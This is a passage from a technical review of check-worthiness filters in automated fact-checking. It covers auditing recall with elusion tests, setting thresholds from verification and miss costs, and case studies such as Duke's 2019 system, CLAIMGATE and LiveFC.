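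Adair and colleagues conclude that automated alerts work best when a person edits them first, but their comparison can't establish this. The edited alerts had run for only about seven weeks, just before an election, and the paper doesn't count the articles they led to. The journalist also knew the newsroom and had more personal contact with it. Students had found some of the claims without ClaimBuster, and a local paper received local claims, which the national fact-checkers had complained about. The Lab was also evaluating its own service.

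A later example is more telling because the claim stayed the same. A tweet by Kanye West about a Wisconsin company had already appeared in the automated emails. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* published a fact-check after Duke's staff contacted its fact-checkers personally, according to *A lesson in automated journalism* (Nieman Lab, 2020), by the Duke lab's two directors. From September 2019, a student also picked one or two claims for a separate email, "Best of the Bot". The first of these emails led to a PolitiFact article, but the directors don't say how many more articles followed.

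Automated alerts can work better than Duke's did. Poynter reports that about one in five articles at Chequeado, a fact-checking organisation in Argentina, began with a claim that its own bot had found. The bot scans Argentine media for Chequeado's staff, which may have made its suggestions more relevant.

None of these results measures recall, because nobody labelled the statements ranked too low to appear in an email. An operator with an automated verifier can ignore the complaints about dull emails, but should take the complaint about CNN's journalists seriously. Before scoring, the operator can remove speakers whom nobody wants to check, which takes almost no effort and saves a verification call for each of their sentences that would have passed the filter.

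### Sentences that need their neighbours

Some claims are almost impossible to recognise from one sentence. Gencheva and colleagues list several that their model missed in the autumn debates, including Trump's "So Ford is leaving" and "It was taken away from her." Without the preceding sentences, neither a model nor a person can tell what the second is about.

Patwari and colleagues quote Carly Fiorina, a Republican candidate, telling a story about helping the National Security Agency after the September 11 attacks. Fact-checkers chose three of the eight sentences in the excerpt. One was "But they must be engaged, and they must be asked", where "they" means private companies. The sentence contains no number, name or past event, so a filter that scores it alone has little basis for passing it.

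Gencheva and colleagues built a model that also used the surrounding text. Among other things, it recorded where a sentence came in the speaker's turn, whether the speaker named an opponent, and whether applause, laughter or cross-talk followed. These features helped most at the very top of the list:

| Measure, averaged over four debates | Without context | With context |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision in the top 5 | 55% | 80% |
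| Precision in the top 50 | 54% | 60% |
| Recall when passing as many sentences as journalists selected | 39% | 43% |

The large gain in the first row comes from only 20 sentences, of which 16 were correct with context and 11 without. The last row matters most for a filter, and it shows a gain of four percentage points. A live filter would also have to wait for the applause before scoring a sentence.

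Giving a model more text may not help. Majer and Šnajder found that adding the four preceding sentences to a detailed prompt made GPT-4 worse at spotting check-worthy claims. Another option is to rewrite a sentence so that it makes sense alone before scoring it, for example by replacing "they" with "private companies". Patwari and colleagues did something similar by replacing pronouns with the names they referred to. On the autumn debates, their best system had higher recall than ClaimBuster (24.8% compared with 14.8%) but lower precision (18.8% compared with 22.6%). It also used different training data and features, so the rewriting may explain only part of the gain in recall.

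The verifier needs the missing information as well, since a search engine can't find evidence about "It was taken away from her." A system that rewrites sentences for verification could rewrite at least those with pronouns before filtering, but it would then rewrite many sentences only for the filter to reject them.

A filter can reject a sentence labelled check-worthy without losing a claim. When fact-checkers highlighted a passage of several sentences, Gencheva and colleagues labelled all of them check-worthy, including some that contain no claim on their own. If the filter passes the sentence that states the claim, rejecting the others does no harm. A tester can allow for this by counting the claims that get through instead of the sentences.

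### How to find the claims the filter missed

An operator can estimate how many claims a filter misses by reading a sample of the sentences it rejected. Lawyers have long faced a similar problem in lawsuits, where one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a huge collection, and a keyword search often leaves most of the collection unread.

*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results looked good to anyone who read only those. The remedy is an elusion test, in which someone reviews a random sample of the documents that the search or the reviewers rejected. The law firm Sidley describes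 this test in its account of a patent case.

The same test works for a check-worthiness filter:

1. Save all the sentences from a given period, including the stopped ones, with their scores.
2. Draw one random sample from the stopped sentences and another from the passed ones.
3. Mix the two samples and hide the scores, so that labellers don't know what the filter decided.
4. Have two people label each sentence by the filter's written rule, and settle any disagreements. They should see the preceding sentences, or they will overlook the same claims as the filter.

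Suppose a filter receives 10,000 sentences from council meetings in a month, passes 1,500 and stops 8,500. The labellers find that 140 of 200 passed sentences and 12 of 300 stopped sentences are check-worthy. Then

- check-worthy sentences passed: 1,500 × 140/200 = 1,050
- check-worthy sentences missed: 8,500 × 12/300 = 340
- recall: 1,050 ÷ (1,050 + 340) ≈ 76%.

Here, a miss rate of only 4% among the stopped sentences means losing almost a quarter of all the check-worthy claims. The sample of passed sentences is necessary because recall depends on the total number of check-worthy sentences. Dimm, who writes about legal search tools, gives a formula that shows this. ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, warns that reviewing only the rejected items can lead to overestimating recall.

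The estimate of 76% is also uncertain. With 12 misses in 300, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 2.1% to 6.9%, or about 180 to 590 missed claims, which puts recall between 64% and 85%. The recall range doesn't include the uncertainty from the passed sample. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that the usual formula for such ranges, based on the bell curve, often gives intervals that miss the true value more than they should. An exact binomial interval, which most statistics software can calculate, is safer for the miss rate.

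#### When the sample contains no misses

If 1% of the stopped sentences were check-worthy, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An operator who finds no misses in such a sample can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, but can't conclude that it is zero. This follows the rule of three, which says that when an event hasn't occurred in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, provided n is larger than 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

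For the council meetings, a limit of 1% means at most 85 missed claims, so recall is at least 1,050 ÷ 1,135, or about 93%. The same clean sample supports a much weaker conclusion when check-worthy sentences are rare. Suppose another filter receives 10,000 tweets and passes 500, of which 200 are check-worthy. If up to 1% of the 9,500 stopped tweets were check-worthy, the filter could have missed 95 claims, and recall could be as low as 68%. To show that recall was at least 93%, the operator would need a clean sample of about 1,900 stopped tweets.

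Labelling mistakes matter more when misses are rare, so the second labeller is worth the extra time. If the labellers wrongly mark 2% of the stopped sentences as check-worthy, a sample of 300 will contain about six false misses, half the example's total of 12.

#### Getting more from 300 labels

Most missed claims probably score just below the threshold, so a purely random sample spends many labels on greetings. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling for a similar problem, estimating how many harmful comments a platform has failed to remove. The operator divides the items into bands by score, samples each band separately and adds up the estimates. For the council meetings, it might look like this:

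| Score | Sentences stopped | Labelled | Misses found | Estimated misses in the band |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1,500 | 150 | 21 | 210 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 3,000 | 100 | 4 | 120 |
| Below 0.1 | 4,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8,500 | 300 | 25 | 330 |

The total is close to the earlier estimate of 340, but the labellers found 25 misses to learn from instead of 12. A poor scoring model makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people decide which sentences are check-worthy. The bottom band still needs a reasonable number of labels, because with only 50, a single miss would add 80 claims to the estimate.

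### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes only the period it covers, and public debate keeps moving to new subjects. Abumansour and Zubiaga (2022), in *Check-worthy Claim Detection across Topics for Automated Fact-checking*, measured how well a filter works on a subject it wasn't trained on. They trained a model on Arabic tweets about 13 of 14 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic.

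Average recall was 63%, but it ranged from 31% on tweets about feminists to 100% on tweets about the boycott of Qatar. Both extremes are based on only about 10 to 15 check-worthy tweets each. Recall was also low on some other topics, including Sudan and normalisation (38%). The share of tweets that were check-worthy ranged from 3% on the Qatar boycott to more than half on Turkey's intervention in Syria. One threshold would therefore produce very different pass rates and precision across topics.

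New topics seem to cause more trouble than the passage of time. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a fake-news classifier, which does a different task but also applies a threshold to a score. On later articles, the classifier did almost as well as before, probably because publishers kept the same house style. On new topics, it still ranked articles fairly well, but its old threshold became unusable. Someone who monitored only a ranking measure could have missed the problem.

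No study has tested how often to audit a check-worthiness filter. A reasonable schedule would be an audit at launch and then every month, with an extra one whenever a major new topic appears, the source of the text changes, or someone changes the model, prompt or threshold. Between audits, the operator can watch the pass rate for each topic, which requires no labelling. If a topic's rate suddenly halves, either speakers are making fewer claims or the filter has started rejecting them, and the operator can find out which by reading a small sample of rejected sentences.

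A general audit can easily overlook a small topic. If social issues make up 2% of the stopped sentences, a random sample of 300 will contain about six on that topic. For a topic where missed claims could do serious harm, such as an epidemic or voting rules, the operator should draw a separate sample of a few hundred stopped sentences on that topic.

Those labels can also help improve the filter. When Abumansour and Zubiaga added 200 labelled tweets on the new topic to the training data, mean average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.55 to 0.65 on average. It rose from 0.56 to 0.85 for Sudan but hardly changed for protests in Lebanon. After retraining, the operator needs a fresh sample for the next audit, because the old one is now part of the training data.

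## Setting the threshold from the costs

An operator learns from an audit how many claims a filter misses. Whether that number is acceptable depends on how much a missed claim costs compared with a verification call. The operator can use these two costs to calculate whether filtering is worthwhile and, if so, what threshold to set.

### When a filter pays

The calculation needs six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
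|---|---|
| v | Cost of one verification call |
| g | Cost of scoring one sentence |
| L | Loss from one missed claim |
| π | Base rate |
| r | Recall |
| p | Precision |

Without a filter, the system verifies every sentence and spends v on each. With a filter, it spends g on scoring each sentence and v on each one that passes. The pass rate is a = πr/p. The operator also loses L on every check-worthy sentence that the filter stops, and these make up π(1 − r) of all sentences. So the filter pays when

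v(1 − a) > g + π(1 − r)L.

The left side is the saving from calls the system no longer makes. The right side is the cost of scoring plus the losses from missed claims.

With ClaimBuster's base rate of 0.235, recall of 0.67 and precision of 0.723, the filter would pass 0.235 × 0.67 ÷ 0.723, or 21.8%, of debate sentences. For every 1,000 sentences, it would save about 782 calls and miss about 78 claims. If scoring costs almost nothing, the filter is worth using only if the loss from a missed claim is below the break-even value of 782 ÷ 78, or about ten calls. This value is an illustration, because Hassan and colleagues measured the base rate and the filter's accuracy on different sets of sentences.

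The cost of ten calls depends on the verifier. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims judged against retrieved text. At that price the break-even loss is about nine cents, and few editors would value a missed claim so low. Searching for the evidence would add to the price. If the verifier is a fact-checker who spends a day on each claim and costs, say, $250 a day, the break-even loss is about $2,500. A filter that misses a third of the claims is therefore much easier to justify when people do the checking than when a cheap program does.

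Scoring can be a significant expense. Scoring 1,000 sentences with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $4.35, almost half the price of verifying them with Astra. At that price, a filter as accurate as ClaimBuster would have a break-even loss of only 3.8 calls.

The base rate matters even more, because when check-worthy sentences are rare, a filter can stop many sentences while losing few claims. On the Texas group's 1,000 political tweets, passing only the top 200 saves 800 calls and misses 10 of the 39 check-worthy tweets, so filtering is worthwhile as long as a missed claim costs less than 80 calls.

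The operator could also verify nothing. With ClaimBuster's debate figures, an operator using the filter makes 218 verification calls to find 157 claims, or about 1.4 calls per claim. If a missed claim costs less than 1.4 calls, verifying nothing is better than using the filter. So this filter is better than verifying everything or nothing only when a missed claim costs as much as about 1.4 to 10 calls.

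### What the loss leaves out

L should include only the harm that verification would have prevented. This is somewhat less than the full harm of a false claim, because verifiers make mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, for example, Astra accepted about 14% of the claims that the evidence didn't support.

The formula also multiplies the number of misses by a single average loss, but the loss from one miss can depend on what else the filter misses. If a candidate repeats a claim three times and the filter stops it once, the operator may lose nothing. If the filter stops nearly every claim about one subject, the harm to the people concerned may be greater than the sum of the individual misses.

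The formula omits some factors that favour the filter. A wrong pass costs v in the formula, but it can also produce a silly verdict that embarrasses the publisher. The formula also omits costs that count against the filter, such as labelling training sentences and running audits. An operator can divide those costs by the number of sentences and add the result to g.

A practical way to estimate L is to ask the editors how many extra verification calls they would accept to catch one more claim. Their answer gives L in calls, which is enough for the formula.

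### Two filters on the same debates

A filter that beats verifying everything may still be worse than another filter. Amatya and colleagues give pass rates for two of the small Gemma models, without correction and with a threshold of 0.5, on the 2,740 sentences from the 2016 debates. The base rate was 26.5%. Per 1,000 sentences, the results come to:

| Option | Calls | Recall | Claims found | Claims missed |
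|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 530 | 0.775 | 205 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 657 | 0.900 | 238 | 27 |
| Verify everything | 1,000 | 1.000 | 265 | 0 |

Switching from the 1B model to the 4B model takes 127 more calls and recovers about 33 claims, or 3.8 calls per claim. Verifying everything takes another 343 calls and recovers the last 27 claims, or about 13 calls per claim. Of these three options, the 4B model is the right choice if recovering a claim is worth between 3.8 and 13 calls. If it is worth more than that, the operator should drop the filter.

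The two models have almost identical F1 scores on check-worthy sentences (0.516 and 0.517), so choosing by F1 would overlook the fact that one misses more than twice as many claims as the other.

Adding GPT-5.2, a better model, to the comparison changes the answer, because Gemma 3 1B is then never the best choice. Based on its F1 scores on the same sentences, GPT-5.2 would make about 214 calls per 1,000 and find 164 claims. Switching from GPT-5.2 to Gemma 3 4B takes 6.0 more calls for each additional claim, while switching to Gemma 3 1B takes 7.7. Anyone willing to make 7.7 more calls per claim would do better with the 4B model. This leaves out the cost of scoring, which is higher for GPT-5.2 but small next to the cost of the calls it saves.

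### The threshold for a calibrated score

If the score is calibrated, the operator can make the same comparison for each sentence. Suppose a sentence scores s, so its chance of being check-worthy is s. Verifying it costs v. Stopping it costs L if it is check-worthy and nothing otherwise, which averages sL. Verifying is cheaper when sL > v, so the rule is to verify when

s > v/L.

If a missed claim costs as much as ten verifier calls, the threshold is 0.1. The mayoral candidate's remark about breakfast, with a score of 0.20, would then go to the verifier. If the score is calibrated, one in five sentences with that score is check-worthy, so catching one claim takes five calls on average, half the cost of missing it. If a missed claim costs no more than one call, no sentence is worth verifying.

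A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a missed claim costs as much as two calls. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, traces the usual 0.5 to standard learning methods, which minimize the number of mistakes and so treat both kinds as equally bad. For a filter, a wrong pass wastes one call, which costs v. A miss costs L but saves the call needed to check the claim, so its net cost is L − v. The two costs are equal when L = 2v.

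This also explains how a filter can be worth using and still have the wrong threshold. If a missed claim counts as a loss of five calls, the filter in the ClaimBuster example is about 390 calls better than verifying everything. But the right threshold is then 0.2, and stopping a sentence that scores between 0.2 and 0.5 loses more on average than it saves.

Elkan's general method starts with a table of what each decision costs in each case. For a check-worthiness filter, it looks like this:

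| Decision | Not check-worthy | Check-worthy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stop | 0 | L |
| Verify | v | v |

The best threshold is the extra cost of a wrong pass divided by the sum of the extra costs of a wrong pass and a miss. Here that is v ÷ (v + (L − v)), or v/L.

A verification call costs the same whether or not the sentence is check-worthy, so the bottom right cell should not be zero. A common shortcut puts a zero there by assuming that correct decisions cost nothing. The threshold would then be v/(v + L), or 0.33 instead of 0.5 when a miss costs as much as two calls. Elkan found a similar mistake in a well-known set of German loan data. Its cost table assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

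The idea of weighing a doubtful answer against the cost of a closer look is older. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied recognition systems that can decline to classify an item and described the best rule for when to do so. In the cost-based version given in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. A check-worthiness filter answers by stopping a sentence, with an expected loss of sL, and abstains by sending it to the verifier, at a cost of v. The main difference is that Chow's systems could give any answer without help, whereas a filter can only stop a sentence or pass it on.

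### When the score is not a probability

The v/L rule fails if the scores don't match real frequencies. The average calibrated score over all sentences equals the base rate, which is about 0.27 for the 2016 debates. According to Amatya and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B gave check-worthy sentences an average score of 0.68 and other sentences 0.48, or about 0.53 overall. With a threshold of 0.1, such a filter would probably pass nearly everything.

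Scores can also be too low. After the nearest-neighbour correction, "I have no loans from Russia" scored −0.33, although the labellers had marked it check-worthy. No value of L would get that sentence past a v/L threshold. It is also a problem when scores bunch near 0 and 1, as those of ClaimBuster's transformer do. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 then hardly changes what passes, so the operator may wrongly believe the filter has become more cautious.

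*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. Elkan's advice for a model that ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities is to find the threshold by experiment. An operator who has done a stratified audit already has the data for this. In the council meeting example, the labellers found these shares of check-worthy sentences among those the filter had stopped:

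| Score | Share check-worthy | Calls per claim recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 14% | 7 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 4% | 25 |
| Below 0.1 | 0% in the sample | Unknown |

If a missed claim costs as much as ten calls, the operator should verify any band in which more than 10% of sentences are check-worthy. That means lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, which adds 1,500 calls a month and recovers about 210 claims. Applying v/L directly to these uncalibrated scores would put the threshold at 0.1. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 would add another 3,000 calls but recover only about 120 more claims, worth 1,200 calls. The Python library scikit-learn has a tool that tries different thresholds on labelled data and can pick the one with the lowest total cost.

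Even a calibrated score goes wrong when the base rate changes. Elkan gives a correction for this, which is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If the base rate changes from π to π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)].

The base rate of check-worthy claims falls from 0.235 in debates to 0.039 in tweets, which reduces the odds to about 13% of their debate value. A tweet that scores 0.5 on the debate scale therefore has a 12% chance of being check-worthy. If a missed claim costs as much as ten calls, the right threshold on that scale is about 0.46 for tweets, compared with 0.1 for debates. This correction assumes that check-worthy tweets look like check-worthy debate sentences, and that other tweets look like other debate sentences. That isn't quite true, so the operator should still label a sample.

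Aiming for perfect recall can eliminate the savings from filtering. *Evergreen* (2026) describes a system that verifies claims about large collections of text, such as restaurant reviews. Before a language model reads the items, a filter discards those that seem unrelated to the claim. With the threshold low enough to keep over 99% of the relevant items, the filter discarded at most 2% of all items and saved almost nothing. Higher thresholds worked for specific questions, such as whether a review gives the number of whiskey varieties, but quickly lost relevant items for broad ones, such as whether a conversation contains a complaint. The same trade-off applies when filtering for sentences to check, although Evergreen's filter selects evidence.

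A filter can have high recall without sending much text for verification. The latest version of Forcha and colleagues' filter for spoken claims, combined with a relevance check, passed 112 of 117 test claims but only 8.7% of a real meeting transcript. The percentage was low because most of a meeting contains nothing the system is meant to check.

### A fixed budget instead of a threshold

Many operators can't choose how many claims to verify. Full Fact says its team can go through only "a tiny fraction" of what politicians and the media produce. At the $8.93 price, verifying the third of a million sentences that its tools process each weekday would cost about $3,000 a day, excluding the cost of searching. An operator with a fixed budget of k calls can rank the sentences and verify the top k. This requires a good ranking, but not a value for L or a calibrated score.

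The drawback is that the number of calls is fixed while the number of check-worthy claims varies from day to day. Suppose a routine council meeting on Monday contains 5 check-worthy claims and a budget hearing on Tuesday contains 35. With a perfect ranking and 20 calls a day, the operator finds all 5 claims on Monday but wastes 15 calls, then misses 15 claims on Tuesday. A perfect filter with a fixed threshold would find all 40 claims with the same 40 calls.

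A threshold suits a verifier that runs on demand, such as a commercial language model. A newsroom needs a ranked list instead, because a threshold could select 35 days of work for its fact-checkers in a single day. An operator with a monthly budget can combine the two by choosing a threshold expected to use up that budget and adding a daily cap on calls in case of a surge.

Every budget implies a value for L, whether or not anyone has chosen it. ClaimBuster's ranking of debate sentences shows how the price of another claim rises further down the list. These figures use the same estimates as before, for a test part of about 2,058 sentences:

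| Places in the ranking | Check-worthy sentences | Calls per claim found |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1–100 | 94 | 1.1 |
| 101–200 | 89 | 1.1 |
| 201–300 | 71 | 1.4 |
| 301–400 | 52 | 1.9 |
| 401–500 | 34 | 2.9 |
| 501–2,058 | 144 | 10.8 |

An operator who stops after 100 sentences passes up claims that take 1.1 calls each. That makes sense only if missing a claim is hardly worse than making a call, or if there is no money for more calls. If the editors consider a missed claim as bad as five calls, the table supports a budget of at least 500 calls. Past rank 500, each claim takes too many calls on average, though some of the sentences just after that point are probably still worth verifying.

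### Weighting claims by falsity and harm

So far, every missed claim has had the same L. But if a claim is true, stopping it usually does little damage, since all the public loses is a confirmation. If it is false but nobody believes it, the loss is also small. A better estimate for a single claim is

L = q × h,

where q is the chance that the claim is false and h is the harm it would do if it were false and went unchecked. The rule becomes to verify when s × q × h > v. The harm h depends in turn on how far the claim spreads, how many people believe it and what they might do as a result.

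Elkan uses credit cards to show why one cost for all cases isn't enough. A bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment, so it should be more suspicious of large payments. Zadrozny and Elkan point out in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001) that when costs vary like this, a system has to learn to estimate both the probability and the cost for each new case.

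A check-worthiness score covers only s. ClaimBuster's labellers decided whether the public would want to know if a sentence was true, not whether it was likely to be false or dangerous. The invented example below shows how this can affect the use of a budget of two calls, with harm and expected loss also measured in calls.

| Sentence | Score s | Chance false q | Harm h | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
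| Unemployment was 4.1 percent last month. | 0.95 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 |
| The city issued 212 building permits in June. | 0.90 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Rents here have gone up by 40 percent since 2021. | 0.86 | 0.40 | 30 | 10.3 |
| You can vote by text message this year. | 0.55 | 0.90 | 200 | 99.0 |

Ranking by score puts the unemployment and permit figures first, while ranking by expected loss puts the voting and rent claims first. The unemployment and permit figures are both probably true, and the verifier would spend the whole budget confirming them. Their expected losses are below the cost of one call, so they wouldn't be worth verifying even with a larger budget. Ranking by score is likely to cause this mistake in practice, because official statistics are full of the numbers that raise ClaimBuster's scores, and politicians often quote them correctly.

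Even false claims often have a value of h close to zero. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) explains why 66 of its 112 items had little or no potential for specific harm. In 24 cases too few people believed the claim, in 19 the topic was inconsequential, in 17 the claim was only narrowly inaccurate, and in six believers lacked the means or motive to act. Full Fact had already chosen all 112 for checking, and fact-checkers tend not to publish checks that find nothing wrong, so the harmless share of what a filter passes is probably higher.

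Professional fact-checkers seem to weigh claims in roughly this way. In *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, 16 of them first rated four qualities in a survey as about equally important. They then searched COVID-19 tweets with sliders that set how much each quality counted, from 0 to 1. The average settings over the whole task were 0.77 for verifiable, 0.73 for likely false, 0.62 for likely harmful and 0.39 for public interest. ClaimBuster's labels are mainly about public interest, the quality these fact-checkers weighted least.

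That tool squares each weighted probability and adds the results, so a claim that is almost certainly true can still rank high if it is verifiable and interesting. Multiplying, as in s × q × h, prevents this because one factor near zero makes the product small. But it also makes the ranking more sensitive to a bad estimate of any one factor.

Harm is the easier factor to assess in advance. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), based on interviews with 23 fact-checkers, found that harm was central to their choices but they usually assessed it ad hoc. The paper offers a structured list of questions, including how likely a claim is to spread and how believable it is. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026) rates false claims about hurricanes and wildfires on both believability and harmfulness, since a convincing claim may have few consequences. According to the International Fact-Checking Network, Full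 Fact's newer models estimate potential harm, though people still decide what to investigate.

The chance that a claim is false, q, is harder to estimate because the verifier hasn't checked the claim yet. The 16 fact-checkers rated likely falsehoods as the hardest of the four kinds of claim to spot. A language model can estimate q from its training, but it may reproduce a popular misconception and would then give a low q to the claim that most needs checking. One precaution is to set a minimum for q, such as 0.1, so that a claim that could do great harm goes to the verifier even if the model rates it as almost certainly true.

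Some labelling rules already include these factors. Ocampo and colleagues count "viral or widely shared false information" and consequential, provably false claims as check-worthy. A model trained on such labels may learn some signs of falsity and harm, but the operator can't tell how much each contributes to a score. Multiplying that score by separate estimates of q and h would also count the same factors twice. Keeping the three estimates apart lets the operator correct one without retraining the filter, for instance when a rumour suddenly starts to spread.

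## What filtered pipelines save and what they lose

To apply the cost formula to a real system, an operator needs to know how much text the filter passes and how many check-worthy claims it discards. Developers usually publish how much text passes, but few have measured how many check-worthy claims are lost.

### Duke's live test in 2019

Researchers at Duke University built a system to show fact-checks on screen while a politician speaks. They first ran it live on the 2019 State of the Union address, according to Duke University's *Data and Technology for Fact-checking (2018-2019)*. Google's speech recognition transcribed the address, and ClaimBuster scored the sentences. A matching program then compared each sentence that scored high enough with a database of more than 19,000 published fact-checks. The system didn't search for new evidence, so it could only catch claims that someone had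 already checked.

Ahlawat, Cheng and colleagues, in *Data & Technology for Fact-Checking*, a poster from April 2019, give the number of sentences left after each step:

| Step | Sentences left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole speech | 395 | |
| Usable transcription | 370 | 94% |
| Passed by ClaimBuster | 199 | 54% |
| Matched to a fact-check | 30 | 15% |

The filter removed 171 sentences, or 46% of the usable ones. The poster doesn't give the threshold, but it was probably well below 0.5, since 54% of the sentences passed and only about 5.6% of sentences in the 2016 primary debates scored above 0.5. A prepared speech may contain more claims than a debate, but it is unlikely to contain ten times as many.

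A low threshold made sense here because looking up a sentence in a database takes little computing. The filter was more useful for preventing bad matches, though some still got through. For example, the program matched the garbled sentence "Members of Congress the state of our Union is strong" to a fact-check about strawberries served to members of Congress. The matching was right only 65–80% of the time, so people still had to review the results.

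The team didn't report how many of the 171 rejected sentences were check-worthy. If those sentences had matched fact-checks as often as the 199 that passed, the filter would have removed about 26 matches, but the real number was probably much smaller. The database limited the system more, since it had no match for 169 of the sentences that passed.

### CLAIMGATE's filter and relevance check

Forcha and colleagues published much more detail about CLAIMGATE, their assistant for spoken claims about traffic law and allergies. It cuts speech into windows, each of which ends after a pause of 3.5 seconds or at 35 words. A window goes through up to four steps, with these median times:

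1. **Filter (2.9 ms).** Two small classifiers score the window, and it passes if either one accepts it. One uses tf-idf word weights, as ClaimBuster's SVM did, and the other is a very small version of BERT.
2. **Retrieval (13.5 ms).** A search program finds the five most similar sections of the official rules.
3. **Relevance check (0.02 ms).** The system stops the window if even the best passage isn't similar enough. The cut-off is the lowest similarity found among the claims used in development.
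4. **Verifier (1.84 s).** A language model with 7 billion parameters compares the window with the rules, and the system labels the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered".

The researchers set each classifier's threshold to reach 95% recall on a separate set of sentences. They generated the training sentences from templates and used different templates for the sentences that set the threshold. This raised recall on the test claims by about ten points compared with a random split. The random split put sentences from the same templates in both sets, which probably made the claims too easy to recognise and the thresholds too strict.

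The choice of non-claims for training mattered even more. At first, the only examples were small talk from traffic stops, and the filter passed 77% of the windows in a transcript of an unrelated lab meeting. The researchers then added 400 off-topic statements and 1,000 windows of everyday conversation. The new filter, together with the relevance check, passed 8.7% of the meeting. For 1,000 such windows, the verifier's median time gives these totals:

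| Version | Windows verified | Verifier time |
|---|---:|---:|
| No filter | 1,000 | 30.7 minutes |
| First filter | 770 | 23.6 minutes |
| New filter with relevance check | 87 | 2.7 minutes |

Filtering and retrieval add at most about 16 seconds, so the new version saves about 90% of the processing time. It passed 112 of 117 held-out claims, two fewer than the first version.

The filter looked best in a lab meeting. In seven live microphone sessions, 48 of 137 windows passed (35%), and 42 of those received a verdict. Nobody labelled the 137 windows, so the number of claims the filter missed is unknown.

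CLAIMGATE could keep up with a single conversation without the filter. A 35-word window takes about 14 seconds to say, and a shorter one ends with a 3.5-second pause, so the verifier would normally finish before the next window closed. The saving matters more for a battery-powered device or a server that handles many conversations at once.

The filter and relevance check also cut the number of verdicts on the 50 lines without claims, from six with the verifier alone to three, all on routine traffic-stop remarks. None of the 30 everyday sentences reached the verifier. But a difference of three lines is too small to show how much the filter adds.

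The main weakness of these results is that the researchers wrote the test claims themselves, because they had no labelled recordings of real traffic stops. They acknowledge that their claims are cleaner than real speech and may leave out the same kinds of claims that the system misses. Four of the five missed claims were about police powers, which the training templates barely covered.

The filter also worked poorly on a new subject. Trained on traffic claims, it recognised only 57% of allergy claims. The relevance check alone, with a new cut-off, passed 146 of 148 allergy claims and none of 25 off-topic lines. However, it passed 10 of 25 routine remarks from a doctor's visit. A developer whose verifier uses a fixed collection of documents could start with a relevance check, which needs only a few dozen sample claims to set up.

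### How filter and verifier errors combine

A pipeline catches a false claim only if the filter passes it and the verifier then recognises it as false. So

share of false claims caught = filter's recall × verifier's recall on false claims.

CLAIMGATE's filter and relevance check passed 112 of 117 claims, and its verifier labelled 39 of 59 false claims "contradicted". Together they would catch 0.957 × 0.661 = 0.633, or about 63% of false claims. The verifier's other answers show what happens to the rest:

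| What happens to a false claim | Out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| The filter or relevance check stops it | 4 |
| The verifier answers "not covered" | 26 |
| The verifier answers "supported" | 6 |
| The verifier answers "contradicted" | 63 |

The numbers add up to 99 because of rounding. The calculation assumes that the filter passes false claims as often as true ones, and that the claims it stops are as hard to verify as those it passes. It also assumes that the verifier's 39 out of 59 doesn't already include claims lost to the filter.

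The first two assumptions don't change the result much. If all five missed claims were false and the verifier would have caught them, the pipeline would catch 34 of the 59, or 58%. If none were, it would catch 66%. Both figures leave out 24 claims from the verifier's test for which the paper gives no filter result.

Most of CLAIMGATE's losses therefore come from its verifier. A perfect filter would raise the share of false claims caught only from 63% to 66%. A verifier twice the size recognised 88% of false claims, which would raise the share to 84%. But it took 15 seconds per claim on the same computer, and it called a true claim false or a false one true 13 times, compared with 5 for the smaller model.

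A weaker filter can lose more false claims than the verifier does. If CLAIMGATE's verifier came after a filter with ClaimBuster's recall of 0.67, the filter would lose 33 of every 100 false claims and the verifier another 23, so the pipeline would catch only 44%.

The six false claims labelled "supported" are worse than the four that the filter removes. The system gives no verdict on a removed claim, but a wrong "supported" label presents a false claim to the listener as true. An operator who measures only the share of false claims caught would treat these two errors as equal.

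### LiveFC and the 2024 presidential debate

*LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes a system that checks live broadcasts against the open web. Its filter is a version of XLM-RoBERTa trained on ClaimBuster's sentences, CheckThat! data and examples from Factiverse. For each claim that passes, a language model writes questions and the system searches Google, Bing, Wikipedia and other sources. Another XLM-RoBERTa model compares the claim with each piece of evidence, and the majority result becomes the verdict.

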